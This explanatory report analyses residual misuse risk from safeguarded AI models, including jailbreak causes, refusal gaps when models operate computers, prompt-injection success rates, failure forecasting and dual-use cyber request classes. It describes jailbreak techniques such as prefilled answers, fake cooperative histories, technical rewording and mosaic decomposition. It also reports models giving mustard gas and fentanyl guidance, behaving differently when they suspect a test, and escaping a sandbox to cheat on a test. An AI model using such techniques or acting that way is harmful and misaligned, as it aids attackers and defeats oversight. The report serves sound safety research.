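# Residual misuse risk from AI systems that behave well in most settings

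## What is residual misuse risk?

Residual misuse risk is the risk of deliberate harm that remains after an AI developer has put all its safeguards in place. Most of the systems concerned are large language models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly operate computers for their users. Misuse means deliberately using such a system to cause harm, from making fake intimate images of a real person to carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or banning an account.

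Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to analysing "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), warn that even the recommended practices cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. The guidelines also note that the risk depends partly on the motives and resources of malicious people, the products that companies build around the model, and the defences society already has.

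### Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the harms AI can do into four areas, largely by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend, as when a hacker gets help attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's wishes, for instance by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but in which human checkers can find no error. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Structural harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented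 it.

The division between misuse and misalignment is practical, because a hostile user calls for different defences from a hostile AI system. The two can overlap, however, as Shah and colleagues note. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off its developer's servers, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this with an incident of misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident counts as misalignment because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. If a criminal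 had used the same models and the same skills to attack the company, it would have been misuse.

A case is harder to classify when a model breaks its developer's rules to help a user who means harm. Anthropic found in tests that two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons development in some settings where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This could be classed as misuse or as misbehavior by the model. This report counts it as misuse if the person set out to do harm and the model helped, however badly the model also behaved.

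### Why good average behaviour is not enough

Testing reduces the rate of accidental mistakes because nobody is trying to cause them, whereas a user who misuses a model is trying to make it fail. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, can produce an excellent record over millions of ordinary conversations. That record is a poor guide to what happens when a user tries to get past the model's refusals, because such a user rewords the question, changes the setting, tries again and keeps whatever works.

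Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 99.9% of the time, independently for each new wording. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but a thousand attempts will produce at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and three thousand with probability of about 95%. These figures are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and the developer may ban the account before the thousandth. A clever user can also do much better than chance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observes that models that normally decline will often comply once someone reframes the request or adds text to it.

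A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and thousands of people can use a jailbreak that one person found. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) points out that many more people look for jailbreaks once a model is public. Many of them don't want to hurt anybody but may publish what they find. So a safeguard that held against every tester before release can fail afterwards, even if the model hasn't changed.

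Rare lapses may matter less when a harm takes many requests, however. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A model that lapsed once in a thousand requests would give that person only a fragment. They would need a bypass that works repeatedly, on different questions, without making the answers worse. Anthropic says it is unsure of this assumption, since someone might extract a whole plan in one sitting. Some other harms need only a handful of requests, so rare lapses matter much more for them.

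### Safeguards, and risk before and after them

A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a simple recipe that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer an unrestricted model would give. Jailbreaks that come close to this are common. Many effective universal jailbreaks are public, and according to Anthropic they defeat the refusals of most current models without further protection.

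Developers therefore use a safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests, answers or a model's internal signals and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They may also use offline monitoring, the analysis of conversations after they happen, to find misuse that real-time checks missed. They look for weaknesses in these safeguards through red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break them. Some then use the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. Developers don't have that control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

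Blocking more requests would reduce misuse, but it would also block legitimate use, because some requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. An explanation of a software flaw, for example, helps both the administrator who must repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. Stricter safeguards generally produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that get blocked. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and give the example of a ban on any text about violence, which would also stop a model from discussing many novels. A developer could eliminate misuse of its model by refusing every request, so the amount of residual risk is partly the developer's choice.

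Clymer and colleagues distinguish the "pre-mitigation" model, which answers every request, from the "post-mitigation" model that the public gets. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could do serious damage. It therefore passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, accepting that this would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The residual risk differs between the two releases, and for Mythos 5 it depends on who holds the accounts.

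### Uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them. It varies enormously between people. CSIS compares an actor's existing expertise, money and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds some of the missing rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for an amateur who has no centrifuges, but it might be more useful to a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

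Marginal risk is the risk that a whole system adds to what other available systems and tools already pose. Its size depends heavily on the baseline, so a model may add a great deal of risk compared with the tools of 2023 but almost none compared with what a rival released last month. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists several baselines in use, including human performance, models from an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one.

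Absolute risk is the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It can be much higher than marginal risk, which is the risk that one developer's model adds. If ten companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, withdrawing any one model would barely hinder someone intent on harm. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the ten models together may pose a serious danger.

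### A formula for the remainder

A rough estimate of what a safeguarded model adds needs only four quantities:

Added successes = attempts × chance of getting usable help despite safeguards × (chance of success with help − chance of success without it)

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of harm. Without the model, 0.1% of them succeed, or one a year, and with its full help 0.5% would. Safeguards limit usable help to 5% of those who try, so the model adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If everyone got help, it would add 4 a year, so the safeguards prevent 95% of the added harm. The residual risk is the remaining 0.2 successes a year.

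The estimate depends heavily on the 5%. If a universal jailbreak spreads to everyone, that figure moves towards 100% and the added harm rises twentyfold, with no change in the model's abilities. Developers do not always know the true figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had to correct its February 2026 assessment after finding that those chats had run without its biological filters.

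Clymer and colleagues give a fuller version, in which safeguards cost people time instead of simply stopping them:

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here *U* is the expected damage the model adds, *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average damage per success. The two *p* terms are the chances that someone who spends time *t* succeeds with the safeguarded model and with no model at all, and *f*<sub>T</sub> describes how much time people are willing to spend. Suppose a novice would need 60 days of work with an unrestricted model, and getting past the safeguards takes him another 40. His chance of success on day 100 is then what it would otherwise have been on day 60. If he would give up after 80 days, he never reaches that chance. On this view, a safeguard that everyone can eventually beat is still worth having if most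 would-be attackers are impatient.

The short formula leaves out several things, most obviously severity. A rate of 0.2 added successes a year is tolerable for website defacements but appalling for pandemics. The factor *D* corrects for this in principle, but people have to guess its value for events that have never happened.

The short formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, as do Clymer and colleagues, who acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. Shah and colleagues expect capable AI to enlarge the pool of people able to do severe harm and to strengthen the incentive to try. Suppose, in the example, that the prospect of help draws in 200 people who would not otherwise have tried. Ten of them get help, and the 190 who are refused try anyway and succeed at the old rate of 0.1%. Together the newcomers add 0.24 successes a year, more than the 0.2 from before. For cyberattacks,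 *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates "efficacy uplift", a better chance that an attack works, from "volume uplift", more attacks, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. The short formula covers only efficacy uplift.

The formula is also weak because it multiplies averages. The 50 people who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled and persistent than the 950 who do not. If the AI's help raises their chance of success from 0.5% to 2%, that adds 0.75 expected successes, nearly four times the first estimate.

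Defenders use the same models to reduce the risk. CSIS reports that in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown software vulnerabilities and produced 11 patches. If such work cut every attacker's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, it would prevent 0.2 successes a year and exactly cancel the original residual. Whether defenders can achieve this depends on the field. Anthropic considers robust defences against biological weapons much harder to build than defences against cyberattacks.

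### Four routes to harm

Harm gets past the safeguards in four main ways:

- The model fails to refuse, because of a rare lapse, a setting that its training did not cover, or a jailbreak.
- The model gives answers that each look acceptable, and the user puts them to a harmful purpose.
- Someone abuses access that the developer reserved for trusted users, by deceiving the people who vet them or by stealing a customer's access key.
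- Someone runs a copy of the model with its safeguards stripped out, after stealing the parameters or downloading an open-weight model.

Anthropic considers a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely way for someone to get sustained help with a chemical or biological weapon from its best-protected models. It considers other routes, including theft of the models' parameters, less likely. This ranking applies when a developer keeps its models on its own servers. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can download them without stealing them.

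## Why does a model that refuses in most settings help in others?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. A language model gets that knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including plenty of chemistry, computer security and other material that a criminal could use. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, this later stage included reinforcement learning from the feedback of people and other AI systems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Such training makes the kinds of answer that get good ratings more likely and other kinds less likely.

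Refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text so far. After refusal training, a request for a weapon recipe makes the opening words of a refusal very likely and the opening words of a recipe very unlikely, but the model can still produce the recipe. Anthropic tests the dangerous abilities of its models partly on "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse.

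A model can fail to refuse by chance, because it occasionally gives an unlikely answer. It can also fail because the request looks so unlike the examples in its refusal training that it was never very likely to refuse.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Later papers still start from this explanation.

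Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A user can write a prompt in which the first two aims conflict with the third. Training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to obey a harmless-looking instruction about the form of its answer. If obeying makes a refusal an implausible continuation, the model may help instead. Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing the instructions in their attacks with neutral or opposite ones, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, stopped giving the harmful answers.

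Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. When a request comes in an unusual form, a model may understand it well enough to carry it out but fail to refuse it, because its safety training contained nothing in that form.

Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 using two sets of harmful requests. The first was 32 requests from the companies' own red teaming, which the developers had already used to guide safety training. The second was 317 new requests that GPT-4 and Claude both refused when asked directly. Attacks that exploited these two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from red teaming. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That improvement was real for direct requests but gave little protection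 against people who used such attacks.

The 96% figure includes any answer that addressed the harmful request, correct or not, so it overstates how much usable help an attacker would have got. It also comes from tests of early 2023 models.

Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not solve the problem. A larger model trained in the same way would have the same conflict between its objectives, and it would gain new abilities that safety training might not cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument is only about scale, so better training could still help, and training has since improved. But the worry about new abilities has held up fairly well, as the tests of models that operate computers show.

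### What later research has added

The two-cause explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. To make the account more precise, the paper classifies jailbreaks by the parts of a model's training that they exploit. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in safety training.

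Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 found failures of both kinds. The model could often be persuaded to write hateful posts if the user claimed a legitimate purpose, which looks like helpfulness outweighing safety. In another exercise, Anthropic had AI investigators probe the model over about fifty rounds, with twenty investigators per round and each round building on earlier findings. Opus 4.6 reliably refused ordinary, direct requests for help making illegal drugs, but it occasionally answered when the same requests used more technical language.

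Mismatched generalisation does not fully explain one of those answers. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the product as fentanyl, yet it still gave detailed guidance on making it. The technical wording had not hidden the nature of the request, so the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when it reasoned less before answering. More reasoning therefore seems to help, but the fentanyl case shows that it does not guarantee a refusal.

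Developers can sometimes remove a weakness by changing the product instead of the model. Earlier Claude models let outside developers write the beginning of the model's answer and have the model continue it. The competing objectives explanation fits this weakness, since a model partway through a helpful answer is less likely to break off and refuse. Anthropic calls the feature a significant avenue for misuse and withdrew it for Opus 4.6. Outside developers could still show the model a false history in which it had already cooperated, though Opus 4.6 was less vulnerable to this than other models.

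A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned openly about whether it was being tested, and Anthropic found that this had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse. When the UK government's AI Security Institute showed an early version of the model a real conversation and a simulated one, the model identified the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5. If models refuse more often when they suspect a test, tests will overstate how often they refuse in real use. Anthropic doesn't think this kept the company from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6, partly because it also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour with real users.

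### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at the computer

The gap between settings was clearest when Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, using ordinary programs such as a spreadsheet. Refusal has to work differently there than in a chat, because the harmful act may be an entry in a file or one step of a longer job, and the request may look like office work.

Such behaviour is harder to test than answers to questions. Davies (2025), head of the UK institute's safeguards team, described an early attempt in his talk *Safeguards in 2025+*. His team gave a model a multi-step criminal task and imitation search tools and websites, so that it could attempt the crime without harming anyone. The model refused at first, but carried out the task after a jailbreak. Davies said that designing these environments took a lot of work, which helps explain why tests of refusals in conversation came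 first.

In Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Opus 4.6, an AI auditor conducted about 2,400 investigations, playing out scenarios with the model and scoring what it did. By these and other measures, Anthropic found the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour comparable to that of the best recent models. This rate included both harm the model did on its own initiative and its cooperation with harmful users. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be, on most but not all dimensions, as well aligned as any frontier model yet released.

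The computer tests were a small pilot outside that scored set. Anthropic let the auditor give the model a simulated computer, sealed off from the outside world, with common office programs installed. The auditor could alter the computer to suit each scenario, for example by planting files for the model to find. The auditor then tried to get the model to help with something harmful.

When models worked through a screen, they assisted with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer when they only exchanged text. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for producing mustard gas, a chemical weapon. In another, it worked on the accounts of a group that the scenario strongly implied was a gang committing heinous crimes. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same environment, so the weakness was not new to Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment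 training was probably less effective when models worked through a screen.

In its summary, Anthropic calls the models' help small. That description fits the help with the gang's accounts better than the detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. Even if the uplift was small, the models had clearly failed to refuse.

A model can have a good overall rating and still behave badly in some cases, because the rating is an average. Anthropic gives the example of a model that provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons 25% of the time and another that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both might get a similar middling score for cooperation with misuse. The computer pilot could not have lowered the main scores, because it did not count towards them. The pilot also found only a few cases in a small set of tests, which is enough to show that a gap exists but not how often the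 models fail.

Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to assess its successor, Opus 4.6, and gave it access to most of the company's internal reports on the new model's behaviour. Opus 4.5 wrote that safeguards seemed "meaningfully less robust" when the model was using a computer than in direct conversation, especially when a harmful request was phrased in technical terms or was part of plausible work. It suggested that Opus 4.6 had learned to refuse in conversation but had not fully carried this over to tool use. This is another case of mismatched generalisation, involving a new way of working rather than an unusual form of text. Anthropic found the assessment largely fair, though it does not regard Claude as an independent authority on such questions.

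Anthropic judged that the problems it had newly found in the two models posed no major new safety risks, but said some deserved further research. It released Opus 4.6 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which sets protections for deployment and security. The decision therefore relied on safeguards around the model as well as on its refusals.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days later, repeated the finding and rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". That rating covers harm that a model causes largely through its own actions inside an organisation, and excludes cases where people's harmful intentions play a central part. Axios put the possible help with "heinous crimes" in its headline and gave the low rating further down, while noting that the assessment concerned models acting without malicious direction. A reader could easily mistake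 the rating for an assessment of the risk of criminals using the model.

### What Anthropic has reported since

Later Claude models improved on some measures and got worse on others. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's reports, says that misuse succeeded less than half as often with Claude Mythos Preview as with Opus 4.6. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, says that Mythos 5 had a low rate of misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with misuse, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in safety tests of coding and computer use.

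Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. It handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own chat website, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation. A business that builds a product on the model without such instructions may therefore get weaker refusals.

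Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, again share one underlying model, so any gap in the model's own refusals is likely in both. Fable's extra protection is mostly in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Overall scores of this kind cannot show whether the gap from the Opus pilot has closed. To find out, a tester would have to give a model the same harmful tasks in conversation and on a computer, and compare how often it refuses in each setting.

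### Rare failures at scale

Even a model with no weak setting will fail sometimes if enough people use it. Suppose it gives harmful help once per million requests and people send it a billion requests. The expected number of failures is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000.$$

A developer could easily see none of these failures before release. Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). A test of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure, and even a test of a million queries would miss it 37% of the time. A model that passes 1,000 randomly chosen queries could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or three million failures in a billion requests.

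The expected number of failures, however, depends heavily on whether the failure rate is measured against all requests or only harmful ones. Most requests are harmless and give the model no opportunity to help a criminal. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the billion requests include 100,000 harmful ones. A model that fails on one in a million harmful requests would be expected to fail 0.1 times, not 1,000.

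The earlier example of one person who keeps trying, with a 0.1% chance per try and about a 63% chance over 1,000 tries, is a case of a general formula. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In that example the person gets one success on average, but sometimes he gets several and 37% of the time he gets none.

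Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts can succeed far less often than independence would predict. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, provide an example. The user in these cases is usually the victim rather than the attacker, but repeated attempts have a similar effect. In coding tasks, with no extra safeguards and without its extended reasoning mode, Opus 4.5 gave way to 0.7% of first attempts. When the attacker had 200 attempts to refine its approach, it achieved 17.5% of its goals. Independent attempts with a 0.7% success rate would have achieved about 75%.

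A model that refuses in most settings probably helps in others because its weaknesses are unevenly spread. If it were vulnerable on only 17.5% of the attacker's goals, with a 4% chance of success per attempt on those, the average success rate per attempt across all goals would be 0.7%. After 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker would have achieved nearly all of the vulnerable goals and none of the others. The average can therefore be low even when repeated attempts almost always succeed on a few requests.

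Opus 4.6 did much better on the coding test, where no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. But when it operated a computer through the screen, a stronger attacker succeeded 20% of the time on the first attempt and achieved 85.7% of its goals within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards cut these figures to 10% and 64.3%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test was simplified and the model always encountered the planted instructions.

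### Forecasting failures before they happen

If a few queries carry most of the risk, a developer can learn more by estimating how close each test query came to succeeding than by counting the successes. Jones and colleagues built a forecasting method on this idea. For each query, they estimate an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test might record only refusals for two queries, even if their elicitation probabilities were one in a million and one in a thousand.

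The method then looks at how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. It converts each probability *p* into a score and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p), \qquad \log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi_n+b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* come from the test. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The developer can then extend the line to a much larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

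For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold rise in the number of queries shrinks it by a third again, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore be expected to succeed about once in 60 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for the worst query in the test.

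Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of up to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from samples of 10,000 to 90,000. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both models from before safety training.

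Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across sample sizes, 72% of forecasts of the single worst query were that close, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler statistical method had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. An underestimate might lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

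To save time, most of these tests measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is a rough substitute for measuring useful help. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. Their forecasts were 75% accurate at predicting whether any query would succeed more than half the time. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one, which is consistent with the 63% calculation.

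A tenfold error is tolerable if a developer wants to know whether to expect no failures or thousands, but less so if the decision depends on whether to expect one failure or ten. The experiments also covered samples at most about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from a thousand queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million.

The method's most serious limitation is that it assumes queries after release will resemble those in the test. The simulated attackers did not learn from refusals, although real attackers can. The assumption also fails when people use a model in new ways. A forecast based on typed conversations, however many, would probably have missed the weakness that Anthropic found when Opus operated a computer.

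Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after launch. A developer can also search for prompts that make the model fail. This search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss common ones, so the researchers see it as a complement to forecasting.

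## How can harm come from answers that each look acceptable?

A model can help a criminal without malfunctioning, by answering a dual-use request such as one for a security scan. A company's web administrator might ask a model to check her server for known weaknesses so that she can repair them. Someone who wants to break into that server could send the identical request, and the answer would be just as useful to him.

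### The dual-use argument

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, sets out the problem almost premise by premise. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with good and bad intentions can send the same request in the same words.
2. Whether the answer leads to harm depends on who asked for it and why.
3. A safeguard that judges only the words has to treat identical requests alike.
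4. It will therefore turn away some legitimate users, help some malicious ones, or do both.

Suppose 10,000 people ask for a scan, of whom 100 are intruders and the rest are owners. A safeguard that refuses every request stops 100 intruders and turns away 9,900 owners. One that refuses half the requests at random stops about 50 intruders and turns away about 4,950 owners. Both safeguards turn away about 99 owners for every intruder they stop, and changing the refusal rate will not improve that ratio.

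In practice, owners and intruders do not always word their requests the same way. Someone who also asks how to keep the scan out of the server's logs is more likely to be an intruder, and a classifier can learn such clues. The argument applies fully only to requests that remain ambiguous. But an intruder can make his request ambiguous by writing it as an owner would.

Some content has almost no legitimate use, so refusing every request for it poses no dilemma. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give child sexual abuse material as an example. They first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as well, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject consented. Many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider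 a worthwhile sacrifice, but they think a refusal to write any emails would be hard to justify. So a blanket refusal can be reasonable even for dual-use content, if legitimate users lose little and the harm is serious.

Besides who asks and why, harm depends on uplift, which is how much the model's help adds to what the person could do without it. Free software already scans servers for known weaknesses, so a model's refusal may delay an intruder by only a few minutes.

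A safeguard can usually consider earlier messages, files and the user's explanation, not just one sentence. But as Wybitul points out, the user supplies this context and can make it up. For example, an intruder can say that he owns the server. Wybitul proposes that developers verify credentials, such as a user's institutional affiliation, before a model answers sensitive questions. The dual-use argument is much weaker against a system that has such evidence.

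Developers can also separate the parts of a job that mostly help defenders from those that mostly help attackers. For example, instructions for repairing a weakness in a server help its owner much more than they help an intruder, but a program that uses the weakness to break in often helps the intruder much more.

### Anthropic's four classes of cyber request

When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it published a list of four classes of cybersecurity tasks it wanted the model's safety classifiers to block or allow. Its terms include "exploit", which means code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and "penetration testing", which means an authorised attempt to break into a system.

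| Class | What puts a task there | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | It helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal or could do very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | It could do great harm but is part of security professionals' daily work | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block for now |
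| Low-risk dual use | People use it more for defence than attack | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | It improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

A single security job can include requests from all four classes. A server's owner might ask the model to analyse her logs (benign), scan her public website (low-risk dual use), break in through a weakness to prove that it is serious (high-risk dual use), and delete the traces to see whether her staff notice (prohibited). She could have a legitimate reason for every step, but an intruder could want the same help.

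Anthropic says that all security capabilities are dual-use, and that defenders regularly use even some of the ones it prohibits, including techniques for evading security software. It blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks. The line between benign and prohibited work can be fine. Taking malicious software apart to learn how it works is benign, for instance, but Anthropic prohibits debugging it.

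For high-risk tasks, Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful cases differ in their context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The text of a request cannot settle that question, so Fable 5 blocks these tasks for everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that lets security professionals apply for models with fewer blocks.

The same request, such as a scan for flaws, can move from high-risk to low-risk when other companies release better models. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Once several rivals can find a certain kind of flaw, blocking Fable 5 gives little protection and deprives system owners of help with repairs.

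Anthropic calls its precautionary blocking a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin was even wider in biology, where Anthropic at first blocked almost all queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It later cut those blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

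*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing in November 2026, the classifiers also blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. They still block penetration testing and exploit writing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

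### How harmless answers add up

Sorting requests into classes works less well if a user can divide a prohibited task into parts that each look benign. Secrets of all kinds can be pieced together in the same way. For example, an analyst who wants to know whether two companies are secretly planning to merge might ask where one company's jet has flown, whether the other has postponed its investor day, which lawyers they have hired and whether either has arranged a large loan. All the answers are public, and each has several innocent explanations.

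Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5% chance that two companies are merging. She then learns four facts from an AI system's answers. Each fact is five times as likely if the companies are merging as if they are not, and the facts are independent of one another in either case. The first fact raises her estimate to only about 2.5%, but all four together raise it to about 76%. None of the answers states that the companies are merging, so a filter that checked each one for that secret would have found nothing.

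In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues used the term "mosaic prompts" for separate requests whose permissible answers combine into something impermissible. They pointed out that a malicious program can consist entirely of ordinary functions. The user has to know how to combine the pieces, which is hard for a novice, but the model might be able to explain that too. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that filtering could not guarantee safety without severely restricting what a model can do. They argued that developers should instead treat misuse as a computer security problem and use access controls and user monitoring.

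The following year, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Tests of jailbreaks usually ask whether a model produced a forbidden answer. Their measure instead captures how much closer an attacker has come to knowing the forbidden answer:

$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here the two *p* terms are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, so the formula multiplies the logarithm by the final probability. In the merger example, using natural logarithms, the leakage is about 0.04 for the first fact and about 3.8 for all four, nearly a hundred times as much.

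One study tested this with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. A small model tried to answer questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe, and it could consult a larger model whose inputs and outputs passed through the same filter. The small model either asked the larger one innocent-looking related questions and combined the answers, or used an automated jailbreak. With one of the small models, average leakage in biology was 0.95 for the innocent-looking questions and 0.43 for the jailbreak. The innocent-looking questions also set off the filter less often, about 0.3 times per attack instead of 1.2.

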